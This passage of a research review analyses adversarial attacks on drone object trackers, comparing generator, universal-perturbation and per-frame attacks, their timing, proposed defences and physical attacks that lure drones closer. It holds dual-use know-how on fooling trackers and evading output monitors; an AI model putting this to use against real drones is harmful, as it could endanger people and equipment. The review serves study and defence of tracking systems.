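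More than 90 per cent of frames had at least six flipped gates, but the average flip rate implies fewer than six per frame, so nearly every frame must have had about six, most likely the gates of blocks 6 to 11. The number of flips varied so little that it is hard to test whether more flips cause worse tracking. Liang, Wu and colleagues found that flips tended to come two frames before a fall in overlap, but the correlation was only −0.11.

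### Swapping the routes

A more direct test separates the changed pixels from the changed routes. On DTB70, Liang, Wu and colleagues ran AVTrack on clean and attacked inputs, each with the routes from the clean run and the routes from the attacked run. Success scores are in per cent:

| Input | Clean routes | Attacked routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| clean | 65.0 | 37.0 |
| attacked | 50.4 | 8.2 |

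Using the wrong routes with an unchanged image lowered the tracker's score by 28.0 points. Changing the pixels alone lowered it by 14.6. Doing both lowered it by 56.8, which is 14.2 points more than the sum of the separate losses. The routes are clearly important, but the attack works best when it also corrupts the data sent along them.

Liang, Wu and colleagues attribute the overwhelming majority of the damage to the routes, because restoring the clean routes undid 81.5 per cent of it on average across six benchmarks. But imposing the attacked routes on clean inputs reproduced only 40.8 per cent of the damage. The larger figure overstates what the routes do alone, because restoring them also removes the extra damage that attacked routes and attacked inputs cause together.

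The test also doesn't show that an adaptive tracker is less robust than a fixed one. The perturbation was trained to flip gates, so it loses part of its effect when the routes are fixed. A generator trained against a version of AVTrack that always runs the same blocks might do more damage than the attack behind the 50.4 per cent result. Until that is tested, it's possible that the gates are only a convenient way to attack a network that would be vulnerable without them.

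### Ablations that disagree

Without the path loss, API reduced AVTrack's success to 35.9 per cent on DTB70 and 31.5 per cent on UAVDT, compared with 8.2 and 8.5 per cent under the full attack. The path loss therefore seems to account for much of API's strength, though the other losses still cut the clean score nearly in half.

Further experiments make the exact contribution uncertain. In one, Liang, Wu and colleagues reduced the weight of each loss to about a tenth, and in others they removed each loss. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

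| Loss | Weight cut to about a tenth | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| path | 65.6 | 35.9 |
| feature difference | 26.1 | 9.8 |
| closeness to the original image | 22.7 | 13.8 |
| flattened score map | 14.6 | 16.6 |

The attack removed 29 points without the path loss but had no effect with a weak one. A small amount of a useful loss should not be worse than none, yet the same reversal occurs for the feature loss and the closeness loss. The full attack scored 10.1 in the weight experiment rather than 8.2, so the set-ups may have differed slightly.

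Unstable training could explain the reversals. If two generators trained with the same settings can differ by 20 points or more, a single run per setting is weak evidence about any one loss. Liang, Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs. The route swap is stronger evidence for the role of the gates, because it compares outcomes under the same attack instead of training a new generator for each case.

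### Defences proposed and defences tested

Liang, Wu and colleagues suggest three defences for adaptive trackers but test none of them. The first is to randomise some gating decisions so the attacker cannot predict the route. This might reduce accuracy even without an attack, since wrong routes on clean inputs lowered success to 37.0 per cent. But a few random changes would presumably do less harm than API's carefully chosen ones.

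Another suggestion is to soften the thresholds, which would remove the jump but also the saving in computation. A soft gate at 0.6 would output 0.6 × B(x) + 0.4 × x, so the tracker would have to run the block to compute B(x). Softening only the gates close to their thresholds would preserve more of the saving, but would do little against an attack that changes the logits by a large amount.

They also propose adversarial training, in which the tracker learns from attacked images, with an added penalty to keep its routes stable. This addresses the deeper gates more directly because it can limit how much a perturbation grows before reaching them. It could also reduce accuracy on clean video.

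Jia, Li and Yuan tested a different defence for Siamese drone trackers, training a U-Net to clean each search region before the tracker processes it. Under Ad2Attack and their stronger U-Net attack, SiamRPN++ recovered to an average of 96.3 per cent of its original success score. With the defence on and no attack, it kept 98.8 per cent.

Their system also raises an alarm when it detects an attack. It caught 98.9 per cent of the attacks that lowered overlap by at least a tenth, and raised false alarms on 4.2 per cent of clean frames. At 30 frames a second, that is more than one false alarm a second, so a drone would need to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

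These results are probably optimistic, because the cleaning network trained on frames altered by the same two attacks used in the test. The tests did not include an attacker who trains a generator against the cleaning network and the tracker together, although the generator's training could simply include both. The network also processes a 512 by 512 image for every frame, as CSA's generator does, which requires considerable computation for a drone.

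In a follow-up, *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*, Jia, Li and colleagues trained a cleaning network to restore the tracker's internal features as well as its output maps. They tested it against CSA, Ad2Attack, SPARK and an attack that distorts internal features. It restored SiamRPN++ to 93.2 per cent of its original success score on average, and SiamAPN and SiamMask to about 91 per cent. All three are Siamese trackers with fixed routes, so it is still unknown whether cleaning the image would stop API from changing an adaptive tracker's gates.

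## Effectiveness lost and speed gained, measured against optimised attacks

It is hard to say how much effectiveness an attacker loses by using a generator or a universal perturbation. Most papers compare their attack with scores that other groups measured on other trackers, and the few tests on a single tracker give conflicting results.

### Scores from different trackers

Li and colleagues compared six attacks by their precision scores on OTB2015.

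| Attack | Type | Tracker | Before | After | Share lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTAA | optimised per frame | DaSiamRPN | 0.880 | 0.050 | 94% |
| SPARK | optimised per frame | SiamRPN | 0.851 | 0.064 | 92% |
| Nakka and Salzmann | one pattern per video | SiamRPN++ | 0.910 | 0.080 | 91% |
| Li and colleagues | universal | SiamFC++ | 0.861 | 0.092 | 89% |
| FAN | generator | SiamFC | 0.720 | 0.180 | 75% |
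| CSA | generator | SiamRPN | 0.851 | 0.458 | 46% |

On these figures, a universal attack does nearly as much damage as RTAA, and CSA does about half as much. But the six attacks were tested on five different trackers, and only SPARK and CSA share one. The order is different in the same authors' figures for VOT2018, where RTAA lowered DaSiamRPN's EAO by 74 per cent and their own attack lowered SiamFC++'s by 98 per cent.

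Even the comparison between SPARK and CSA depends on the tracker. SiamRPN uses AlexNet, the backbone on which SPARK works best. *LRR* (2024), a paper on defending trackers, reran both attacks on SiamRPN++. With the MobileNet backbone, SPARK was still stronger, lowering precision on OTB100 to 0.322, compared with 0.409 for CSA. With ResNet-50, CSA was much stronger, lowering precision to 0.472, compared with 0.698 for SPARK.

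RTAA's strength varies too. The next table shows how much precision five trackers lost to it on UAV123.

| Tracker | Precision lost to RTAA | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DaSiamRPN | 94% | Jia and colleagues |
| RT-MDNet | 83% | Jia and colleagues |
| AVTrack | 68% | Liang, Wu and colleagues |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 51% | *LRR* |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 48% | *LRR* |

The first and last rows differ by 46 points, almost as much as RTAA and CSA do in the previous table. Some of this gap may come from differences in the code, since three groups ran these tests.

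### Cheap and optimised attacks on AVTrack

Liang, Wu and colleagues tested API and eight other attacks on AVTrack, the adaptive drone tracker. The table shows what share of its success score AVTrack lost under six of these attacks and under random noise. FGSM, a standard attack, takes a single gradient step on each frame.

| Attack | Work per frame, as designed | DTB70 | UAV123 | UAVDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
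| API | one generator pass | 87.3% | 88.8% | 85.5% |
| RTAA | several gradient steps | 81.0% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| FGSM | one gradient step | 46.6% | 34.9% | 29.3% |
| Universal perturbation | one addition | 44.9% | 37.9% | 65.4% |
| Nakka and Salzmann | one addition | 44.8% | 29.9% | 59.8% |
| CSA | one generator pass | 26.9% | 25.4% | 39.5% |
| Random noise | one addition | 4.9% | 3.3% | 9.9% |

The universal perturbation in the fourth row follows the method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed for photographs. On DTB70 and UAV123, it did a little over half as much damage as RTAA, and CSA did about a third as much. On UAVDT, the universal perturbation did almost as much damage as RTAA. Random noise also did two to three times as much damage there as on the other two benchmarks, so AVTrack may be more fragile on those videos. Averaged over all six drone benchmarks in the paper, the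 success score fell by 70 per cent under RTAA, 45 per cent under the universal perturbation and 28 per cent under CSA.

API did more damage than RTAA on every benchmark, so a generator might not have to lose effectiveness. But the comparison is not neutral, because Liang, Wu and colleagues retrained the other attacks on AVTrack themselves. Retraining is better than copying scores from other papers, but each rival's results depend on how well they retrained it.

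They say they kept the rivals' original settings, but this can't be entirely true. They list a bound of 3.1 per cent, or 8 out of 255, for every rival except one, whereas RTAA originally used 10 and CSA had no cap. RTAA's loss also needs the classification and regression outputs of a Siamese tracker. AVTrack instead produces maps of scores, sizes and offsets, so they must have adapted the loss, but they don't describe how. But API had a smaller bound than RTAA, so a stronger perturbation does not explain its lead.

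The more basic problem is that API's loss targets AVTrack's gates, which RTAA's loss ignores. Without its gate loss, API lowered the success score by 45 per cent on DTB70 and 46 per cent on UAVDT, well behind RTAA. API's ablations are erratic, so these two figures are uncertain, but they suggest that API leads RTAA because its loss was designed for this type of tracker.

Nobody has reported an attack that uses API's loss with gradient steps on each frame. Such an attack could start from the generator's output and improve it for the current frame, so with enough steps it should reach a loss at least as low as the generator's. API's lead over RTAA is therefore weak evidence about generators in general.

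FGSM, which takes a single gradient step on each frame, did about as much damage as the universal perturbation on two benchmarks and much less on UAVDT. Guo and colleagues had found a similar weakness in targeted attacks on an AlexNet tracker, where one step per frame succeeded in 8.0 per cent of frames and ten steps in 69.6 per cent. Access to the current frame seems to help an attacker only after several gradient steps, and those steps make optimised attacks slow.

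### A smaller gap on SiamRPN++

The tests in *LRR* are a useful second comparison because they were designed to evaluate a defence, not to promote a new attack. The table shows the precision of undefended SiamRPN++ trackers, averaged over three trials.

| Attack | ResNet-50, OTB100 | ResNet-50, UAV123 | MobileNet, OTB100 | MobileNet, UAV123 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.914 | 0.795 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
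| RTAA | 0.327 | 0.412 | 0.256 | 0.393 |
| SPARK | 0.698 | 0.408 | 0.322 | 0.225 |
| CSA | 0.472 | 0.465 | 0.409 | 0.422 |

Measured by loss of precision, CSA did about 75 per cent as much damage as RTAA on OTB100 and around 90 per cent as much on UAV123. Against the AVTrack tracker, it did less than a fifth as much on UAV123. So using this generator can sacrifice very little of the attack's effectiveness or most of it, depending on the tracker.

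One likely reason is that Yan and colleagues designed CSA's loss for SiamRPN++'s output maps, so a version adapted to AVTrack may fit less well. Similarly, RTAA may fit SiamRPN++ less well than it fits DaSiamRPN.

Nakka and Salzmann measured their stored pattern on the same MobileNet tracker and the same two benchmarks as these tests, which did not include a universal perturbation. The pattern lowered precision by 68 per cent on OTB100 and 54 per cent on UAV123, compared with 70 and 51 per cent for RTAA in the other paper. It was about as effective as RTAA, even though it was transferred from the ResNet-50 version of the tracker.

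Comparing scores across papers is risky, but both groups ran CSA on this tracker, so their results for it can be checked against each other. When CSA attacked the template and search regions, Nakka and Salzmann measured a precision of 0.431 on OTB100 and 0.452 on UAV123, within about three points of the figures in the table. The two set-ups therefore seem similar enough for a rough comparison.

SPARK lowered precision by 72 per cent on UAV123, more than the stored pattern did. On OTB100 it lowered precision by 62 per cent, slightly less than the stored pattern. A universal perturbation can therefore match some optimised attacks on a Siamese tracker, but there is no evidence that it matches the best attack optimisation could produce.

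There is less evidence on steering trackers along a chosen path. On OTB100, SPARK kept SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 near the chosen path in 23.8 per cent of frames. Nakka and Salzmann's video-specific patterns achieved 53.7 per cent for constant directions and 45.6 per cent for offset paths on the same type of tracker. These patterns need less computation, but their higher scores may not reflect a better method, because the paths differed and the patterns' bound of 16 allowed much larger changes than SPARK typically makes.

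### The IoU attack is slow without being strong

*IoU Attack* (2021) introduced a method that needs only the tracker's predicted boxes. For each frame, it tries a series of noisy images to find those that lower the overlap between the new box and the original one with the least added noise. It combines this overlap with a second one that takes the previous frame's box into account, so the error carries over from frame to frame. The tracker has to run again for every trial image.

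Nakka and Salzmann compared it with their stored pattern on OTB100. FPS stands for frames per second.

| Tracker | FPS: no attack | IoU attack | Stored pattern | Success: no attack | IoU attack | Stored pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiamBAN | 72.3 | 5.6 | 71.7 | 0.692 | 0.513 | 0.198 |
| SiamCAR | 71.2 | 4.3 | 70.2 | 0.696 | 0.595 | 0.292 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 94 | 4.5 | 90 | 0.657 | 0.505 | 0.212 |

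The IoU attack was even slower on VOT2018, at 1.6 to 3.5 frames a second. It was not run on UAV123 or LaSOT because it would have taken too long. At 2.45 frames a second, its speed against SiamCAR on VOT2018, the 690,000 frames of LaSOT's test videos would take about 78 hours.

For an attacker without the victim's weights, the stored pattern is clearly the better choice against these three trackers. But the result is little guide to how much effectiveness a universal perturbation loses compared with an optimised attack, because the IoU attack searches without gradients. In the *LRR* tests, the IoU attack was the weakest of the four on both SiamRPN++ trackers, and the ResNet-50 version had a precision of 0.759 on OTB100 under that attack, so spending more time on each frame does not by itself make an attack strong.

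### Milliseconds added per frame

Papers often report an attack's slowdown in lost frames per second, which is misleading because the added time per frame depends on the tracker's original speed. Nakka and Salzmann write that CSA slowed trackers by 35 frames a second on average. A drop from 94 to 59 frames a second adds only 6 milliseconds per frame, but a drop from 50 to 15 adds 47. The next table therefore gives the added time in milliseconds, calculated from frame rates where the papers do not state it.

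| Attack | Tracker | Source | Time per frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored pattern | SiamCAR | Nakka and Salzmann | 0.2 ms |
| API | AVTrack | Liang, Wu and colleagues | 3.4 ms |
| Ad2Attack | AVTrack | Liang, Wu and colleagues | 7.5 ms |
| CSA | SiamRPN++ | Yan and colleagues | under 9 ms |
| CSA | AVTrack | Liang, Wu and colleagues | 46 ms |
| CSA | SiamCAR | Nakka and Salzmann | 50 ms |
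| SPARK | SiamRPN (AlexNet) | Guo and colleagues | 62 ms |
| Universal perturbation | AVTrack | Liang, Wu and colleagues | 75 ms |
| RTAA | AVTrack | Liang, Wu and colleagues | 205 ms |
| IoU attack | SiamCAR | Nakka and Salzmann | 219 ms |
| Ten gradient steps | SiamRPN (AlexNet) | Guo and colleagues | 326 ms |

The reported times for CSA differ by more than the difference in hardware can plausibly explain. Yan and colleagues measured less than 9 ms on an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card. Nakka and Salzmann used a V100, a data-centre card, and saw SiamCAR slow from 71.6 to 15.6 frames a second, or about 50 extra milliseconds per frame. The AVTrack test gives a similar figure.

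One possible cause is that the lower figure covers only the generator's own computation. CSA also resizes each search region twice, and copying images between the CPU and GPU can take time. The GPU runs in the background, so a timer that does not wait for it to finish underestimates the time taken. None of the three papers breaks the time down. The difference matters because most trackers remain fast enough for live video with an added 9 ms, but not with 50 ms.

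The 75 ms per frame added by a universal perturbation is even stranger. It cut AVTrack's speed from 79.5 to 11.4 frames a second, though the attack should need only one addition per pixel value. Nakka and Salzmann's stored pattern added between 0.1 and 0.5 ms on three trackers. Liang, Wu and colleagues also list 29.7 frames a second for Nakka and Salzmann's attack, which is an extra 21 ms per frame. That would make sense if Liang, Wu and colleagues ran the generator on every frame.

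The paper's universal perturbation was almost exactly as slow as FGSM, which reached 11.2 frames a second. The code may still have computed a gradient for every frame, in which case the attack was not really universal and the 44.9 per cent loss on DTB70 is weak evidence of how well stored patterns work. Alternatively, the measurement may have included the time spent computing the pattern beforehand. The paper and its appendix do not describe the implementation or the hardware used to measure the frame rates. The only processors they name are the four RTX 4090 cards used for training.

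Li and colleagues' timing figures have a smaller problem. They list 8 ms per frame for Nakka and Salzmann's video-specific attack, which runs its generator only once per video. Spread over the 590 frames of an average OTB video, those 8 ms come to about 0.014 ms per frame, plus the time to add the perturbation. They also list 41.4 ms for SPARK, while Guo and colleagues report 62.1 ms for its targeted version.

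SPARK also shows that optimisation need not take hundreds of milliseconds. In Guo and colleagues' targeted test, it kept the tracker near the chosen path in 78.9 per cent of frames. That was a higher share than an attack using ten fresh gradient steps per frame achieved, and SPARK took about a fifth of the time. On a graphics card twice as fast, its average time would fall to about 31 ms, not counting the tracker's own processing time.

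### When the attack runs on separate hardware

The drop in tracker speed matters most if the attack and the tracker share a processor. If the attacker alters the video on another machine, the delay before each frame reaches the tracker matters instead.

Running CSA on a separate machine from the tracker adds little speed, because the two cannot work at the same time. CSA needs the tracker's latest box before it can perturb the next search region, and the tracker then needs the perturbed frame, so their times still add up. SiamCAR takes 14 ms per frame. If CSA takes 50 ms, the pair handles about 16 frames a second, whether on one machine or two. If CSA took 9 ms, the pair would handle about 43.

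If the slower pair processed every frame from a 30-frames-a-second camera, it would fall another 31 ms behind with each one. After 100 frames, the tracker would be about three seconds late. To keep up, the attacker would have to drop about half the frames.

An attacker could avoid some of the waiting by guessing where the next search region will be. This is plausible for a predictable target, but a wrong guess would misplace the perturbation. The attacker could also add a perturbation computed from an earlier frame, but Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would weaken an attack fitted to single frames. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it does not depend on the current frame, and placing it takes a fraction of a millisecond once the box is known.

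Delay can also hurt the tracker even without a perturbation. A target that moves 10 pixels per frame at 30 frames a second moves 15 pixels in 50 ms, so a box that fits the delayed image perfectly is 15 pixels behind the real object. This lag adds to the damage in an untargeted attack, but it may also reveal that something is wrong.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use the same loss and the same tracker for all three kinds of attack: gradient steps on each frame, a trained generator and a single universal pattern. Any difference in results would then come from the method of attack rather than the loss. The per-frame attack would also need enough gradient steps that adding more no longer helped. SPARK takes only two steps on most frames, so an attack that outperforms it may still be weaker than one optimised for longer.

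A comparison of the attacks should use the same perturbation bound for each, report the average change and SSIM, and include random noise of the same size. CSA's average change was only about 1 in the example that Yan and colleagues published, so another attack with the same bound of 8 could alter the image far more.

Researchers should train the generator and the universal pattern on videos outside the test set, and repeat the training several times because API's ablations suggest that results can vary widely between runs. They should test the attacks on at least one Siamese tracker and one transformer, and report white-box and transfer results separately, since an attack that fits one network very closely may transfer badly.

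All the attacks should be timed on the same machine, and the times should include resizing, copying and waiting for the graphics card to finish. Average times can hide long pauses. SPARK takes ten gradient steps on the first frame of each 30-frame block. If its time is proportional to the number of steps, that frame takes about 280 ms, although the average is 62 ms.

The most realistic test would play the video at the camera's speed and give the tracker only the frames that the attack finishes processing in time. A slow attack would then perturb fewer frames, but any tracking errors caused by its delays and dropped frames would count towards its measured effect. Researchers could separate these errors from those caused by the perturbation by repeating the run with the same delays and dropped frames but no perturbation.

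## Whether these attacks would work on drones and embedded systems outside the laboratory

In these papers, "practical" usually means that an attack takes little computation. Li and colleagues describe universal perturbations as "more practical" than frame-by-frame attacks because they need only additions once tracking starts. They call Nakka and Salzmann's video-specific attack ill-suited to real systems because it still has to run a network for each video, and the attacker may have no spare computing power. But they also write that their own method changes the network's input, not the camera's. An attacker would therefore need access to that input, however little computation the attack takes.

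A second difficulty is that nearly all the published scores come from recorded video, where the tracker's output has no effect on the next frame. When a drone steers by its tracker, every tracking error changes what the camera films next.

### What each attack requires

Every method in the table except the IoU attack also needs the weights of the victim tracker or of a substitute, at least during training.

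| Attack | What it changes | What it needs once a video starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTAA, SPARK | every search region | the last box, the current crop, and gradients from the tracker or a substitute |
| One-shot attack | the template | the first frame and its box, and time to optimise before tracking begins |
| CSA, API | every search region | the last box, the current crop, and a generator running alongside |
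| Ad2Attack | every search region | the same, plus the size of the previous search region |
| Nakka and Salzmann's stored pattern | every search region | the last box and its size |
| Their twelve steering patterns | every search region | the last box, its size and a chosen path; for an offset path, the target's true position |
| Li and colleagues' patch | the template once, then every search region | a chosen path; for an offset path, the target's true position |
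| IoU attack | every frame | the tracker's box for each of many trial images |

Most of these attacks change a crop that exists only inside the tracking software. An attacker who can alter only the camera frame would have to resize the pattern to match the crop's size in the frame and place it exactly where the tracker will crop next. Even a universal perturbation, which is fixed relative to the crop, would have to change size and position in the frame whenever the predicted box does. For a 50-pixel target, the pattern would be 201 pixels wide, and if the predicted box shrank to 40 pixels, it would be 161.

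Nakka and Salzmann report no test of a stored pattern that is slightly out of place, so it is unknown how precisely the pattern must be placed. Any margin for error would be narrower in aerial video, because one cell corresponds to less than 2 pixels in the frame for a 15-pixel car, compared with 6 pixels for a 50-pixel target.

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks a different kind of tracking system, which detects every object in a frame and then links the detections into tracks. The detector processes the whole frame, so a universal perturbation can stay fixed to the frame and the attacker needs no bounding box. The attack also leaves the grey padding around the image unchanged, because an attacker who controls only the camera's picture could not alter it. None of the single-object attacks in the table has this restriction.

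### Noise, compression and resizing

The effect of camera noise and compression depends on where the attacker alters the image. If the attacker alters the crop, both have already happened and the perturbation reaches the network intact. If the attacker alters the video earlier, the perturbation has to survive every later processing step. Video compression discards much of the faint, fine detail that makes up many perturbations, and rounding to whole pixel values removes changes smaller than half a level. An attacker who can't alter the crop therefore needs a more robust perturbation.

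Neither Fu and colleagues nor Liang, Wu and colleagues tested whether their perturbations survive compression or camera noise. However, SiamAPN tracked almost as well when Fu and colleagues only shrank and enlarged its search regions, so it evidently needs little of the detail that resizing removes. If a perturbation depends on that detail, a drone could weaken it by resizing every crop the same way, with almost no loss of accuracy.

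They did not try this as a defence, and it might not work for long. CSA's search-region generator already copes with a resizing step, so an attacker could probably train one to cope with this defence too.

Embedded boards also often run networks at reduced numerical precision, which could weaken an attack. Gu and colleagues computed their perturbations on the ordinary version of each detector and then tested them on a 16-bit version running on the board. The perturbations still produced large numbers of false detections. Coarser 8-bit networks might behave differently, and so might Siamese trackers.

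### When the tracker steers the camera

According to *FlyTrap*, a typical tracking drone turns or changes height to keep the predicted box in the middle of the image, and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. Both reactions can increase an attack's effect.

Suppose a perturbation moves the box 13 pixels to the left of a motionless 50-pixel target. In recorded video, the tracker centres its next search region 13 pixels too far left. A drone would also turn left to centre the box, shifting the whole scene right in the image. If the scene moves 5 pixels before the next frame, the target is 18 pixels from the centre of the search region instead of 13. If the drone keeps turning, the target eventually leaves the camera's view, and a wider search of the image cannot find it.

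If an attack holds the box at 80 per cent of the target's true width, a drone that uses box width to keep its distance will fly forward until the box looks as wide as before. A drone that started 10 metres from the target would stop at 8. If the attack keeps shrinking the box, the drone would not settle at any distance. CSA and Ad2Attack are both trained to shrink the box, so in flight they might bring a drone closer to its target, an effect that a success score does not measure.

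These calculations assume a controller that accepts every box. A controller that limits speed or ignores sudden jumps would react less, and it might stop following the target when the tracker's confidence score is low. A given attack could therefore be stronger or weaker in flight than on the benchmarks, depending on the controller, which the benchmarks leave out.

*FlyTrap* also argues that making a tracker lose its target is only a temporary problem, since an operator can select the target again. This is a fair objection to attacks on the template, which the attacker would then have to repeat, but it is less convincing against a pattern added to every search region. Nakka and Salzmann's attack made SiamRPN++ fail so often on VOT2018 that, at 30 frames a second, an operator would have to reselect the target about twice a second. Nobody could keep up with that by hand, although the operator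 would notice the attack.

Automatic checks on the tracker's output may help detect these attacks. One monitor, PercepGuard, examines the last ten boxes and raises an alarm if they do not change as a pedestrian's would. In *FlyTrap*'s tests against four trackers, it raised an alarm for an average of 60.7 per cent of the ordinary attack's output. When the attack was also trained to keep the boxes plausible over time, the average fell to 2.8 per cent. The digital attacks in this literature were not designed to evade such a monitor, so it might catch those that make the boxes jump about, but an attacker who trained against it could remove that protection.

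Other sensors may offer similar protection, but this is also uncertain. *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* cites an earlier attack that worked on a driving system combining camera detections with lidar, satellite positioning and motion sensors. That attack optimised each image separately and fooled a detector. Nobody appears to have tested a stored pattern or a generator that attacks trackers on a drone that checks its camera against a second sensor.

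### Which tests involved a drone

The tests that went beyond the standard benchmarks differ greatly in how much of a working drone they included.

| Test | Set-up | What the attack changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and colleagues (Ad2Attack) | three sequences on a Jetson AGX Xavier, probably recorded | search regions |
| Liang, Wu and colleagues (API) | a "UAV Tracking Platform" with no hardware named, probably recorded | search regions |
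| *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* | a small indoor drone in flight, linked by wifi to a desktop computer | camera images |
| Gu and colleagues | recorded driving video on a Jetson AGX Orin | whole frames |
| *FlyTrap*, first test | a self-built drone that a person carried along the ground | a printed object in the scene |
| *FlyTrap*, second test | three consumer drones in flight | a printed object in the scene |
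| *Banshee* | a commercial drone, on a bench and in flight | the motion of the camera mount |

Fu and colleagues call their experiment a real-world test on a typical drone platform, but they do not state whether a drone was flying. They plot the overlap between the predicted box and a ground-truth box over each sequence, and report nothing about a drone's position or path. They probably filmed three sequences, labelled them and ran them through the board. Even if a drone was in the air, the test does not show how the attack would affect closed-loop flight unless the attacked tracker was steering the drone.

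The reported speed of 72 frames a second shows that a generator can run on embedded hardware, but it is unclear whether the figure includes the tracker. If it does, the generator and tracker together easily keep up with a camera running at 30 frames a second. If the attack alone takes 1000/72 ≈ 14 ms, the tracker has about 19 of the 33 ms between frames left, so it would need to run at more than 51 frames a second by itself.

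API's platform figure is even less informative. It shows boxes and overlap curves for a perturbation added to the search region, and the paper names no drone, board or flight. Liang, Wu and colleagues warn of collisions in high-speed flight but did not test this. Their speeds of 79.5 frames a second without the attack and 62.5 with it may not hold on embedded hardware. On a board three times slower, they would fall to about 27 and 21, so the tracker would be too slow for a camera running at 30 frames a second even without the attack.

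The indoor-drone experiment tested the attack in a closed loop. A generator was trained together with a second network, which chose where a false box should appear and was rewarded according to how the vehicle moved. A third component decided in each frame whether to attack. The victim, however, was a YOLO object detector that searched each full frame afresh and kept the highest-scoring box of the right class. It had no template and no search region around the last box, so the test does not show how the attack would affect a Siamese tracker. The computation also ran on a desktop machine, not on the drone.

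Gu and colleagues provide the most careful measurements of a universal perturbation on an embedded board, though they aimed to delay the system rather than move a bounding box. They trained one pattern per detector on 17 driving videos and tested it on 593 frames from four others. At a perturbation bound of 8, detection and tracking with ByteTrack took 9 to 47 per cent longer, and no frame missed its 33 ms deadline. The delays became severe only at a bound of 32. With one detector, ByteTrack then missed 62 per cent of its deadlines, and two slower trackers missed all of them.

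A small, consistent effect on the board's output was therefore not nearly enough to make the system fail in real time. This result does not apply directly to single-object tracking, where small errors can accumulate, but it is a reason not to infer damage to a whole system from damage to one network's output. These timings also exclude image preprocessing and the decoding of the detector's output.

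Limited computing power on board may help the attacker by restricting the choice of tracker. *Banshee* notes that transformer trackers and those that learn online are often too demanding for drones, which leaves correlation-filter and Siamese trackers. That would exclude DiMP and the transformers, which best resisted attacks trained on SiamRPN++. Adaptive trackers such as AVTrack are designed to run transformers on board, so the attacker's advantage may shrink, although API shows that these trackers have weaknesses of their own.

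### Physical attacks on tracking drones

Physical attacks do not need access to the network's input, because they change what the camera records. However, they are affected by conditions such as distance, viewing angle and light, which do not affect a digital perturbation.

The printed pattern in *FlyTrap* makes the tracker's box shrink, so that the drone comes closer. In the first closed-loop test, a person carried the drone forward from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, stopping when the shrunken box had regained its original size. All the runs ended within 9 metres, but if the starting distances were a metre apart, four of the seven were already within 9 metres. Coming within half a metre is a better test. Only the patterns designed to keep working as the drone approached passed it, and they did so in every run. The person and the place were the same as in the training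 videos, and the attacker had access to the tracker's weights.

Results varied much more on consumer drones, whose software the researchers did not know. Each of the three drones made ten flights. One started at 12 metres and came within 9 metres in six flights, within 6 metres in three, and never within half a metre. The other two normally follow at about 2 metres, and they came within half a metre in six and eight flights. The paper suggests that these two very light drones lack checks on the tracker's state that the first drone has. If so, the attack's success depends as much on the software around the tracker as on the tracker itself.

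Only one of the printed patterns worked on the consumer drones. It was computed on MixFormer, a transformer tracker, and looked somewhat like a standing person. It had also transferred best between open-source trackers in digital tests, with an average score of just 18.2 per cent. The paper suggests that patterns computed on transformers transfer better than those computed on convolutional networks. Nakka and Salzmann's pattern and CSA's generator both came from a convolutional tracker, so using a transformer instead might have made them more general. However, API transferred poorly from one adaptive transformer to another, so the improvement might have been small.

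The same experiments include a simple baseline, a printed photograph of the tracked person. It scored 36.0 per cent on familiar people and places, compared with 53.6 for the optimised patterns. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph fell to 12.6 per cent and the patterns to 34.0. Optimisation therefore helped most on scenes a pattern was not made for, which are also the scenes a universal perturbation is meant to work on.

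*Banshee* uses sound to make the camera's view drift until the tracker switches to a different object. It changes no pixels in the image and adds no object with a special pattern. Across five trackers in simulation, it caused a switch in 75.0 per cent of trials and a lost target in another 18.6 per cent. In real-world tests, its overall success rate was 95.5 per cent. The attack exploits the assumption that an object moves only a short way between frames. Using a small search region depends on the same assumption.

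To achieve this high rate, the attacker must have studied an identical camera mount, observe the scene with separate sensors and have a second object near the target. The tests also took place without other objects nearby. But the attacker needs neither the tracker's weights nor its input, both of which nearly every digital attack requires.

These results show that an outsider can mislead the tracker on a real drone, but not that a digital perturbation with a bound of 8 could do so. Neither attack is limited by such a bound or enters the system where a digital perturbation would.

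### The dispute over practicality

Fu and colleagues argue that Siamese trackers are widely used on drones and that their sensitivity to small perturbations is a "huge hazard". Li and colleagues see the main danger in trackers following wrong paths that look plausible. *FlyTrap*, however, argues that digital attacks on trackers are often not physically feasible and that research on them has concentrated on offline video.

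A related objection is that an attacker with this much access does not need a perturbation. An attacker who can rewrite the crop in every frame could replace it with a blank or old image. If the attacker can also read the tracker's last box and change data inside the same software, they might be able to change the box directly.

A faint perturbation is harder to notice than a blank image, but this matters only if someone sees the altered image. If the attacker changes the crop inside the tracker, the operator's video is unaffected, so an SSIM close to 1 does nothing more to hide the attack from the operator. If the attacker changes the video that the operator watches, faintness does matter, but the perturbation then has to survive compression and resizing, and the attacker may have to estimate the box instead of reading it. The papers measure their attacks in the first case but use the second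 to justify their limits on visibility.

The threat would be real if an attacker could alter the frames but not the tracker's output, and a person or program were watching the video. A universal perturbation would suit this case better than a generator, since it needs little computing and does not depend on the current image. Whether it would work depends on placement errors and image processing, and would have to be tested, since it cannot be determined from the published benchmark scores.

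The attacks can also help engineers build more robust systems, whether or not a realistic attacker could use them. *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* points out that engineers have long made control systems more robust by studying the worst case, and Fu and colleagues list better trackers among their aims. Attacks that need little computation suit this purpose because they can produce many altered frames for training. Jia, Li and Yuan trained their cleaning network on such frames.
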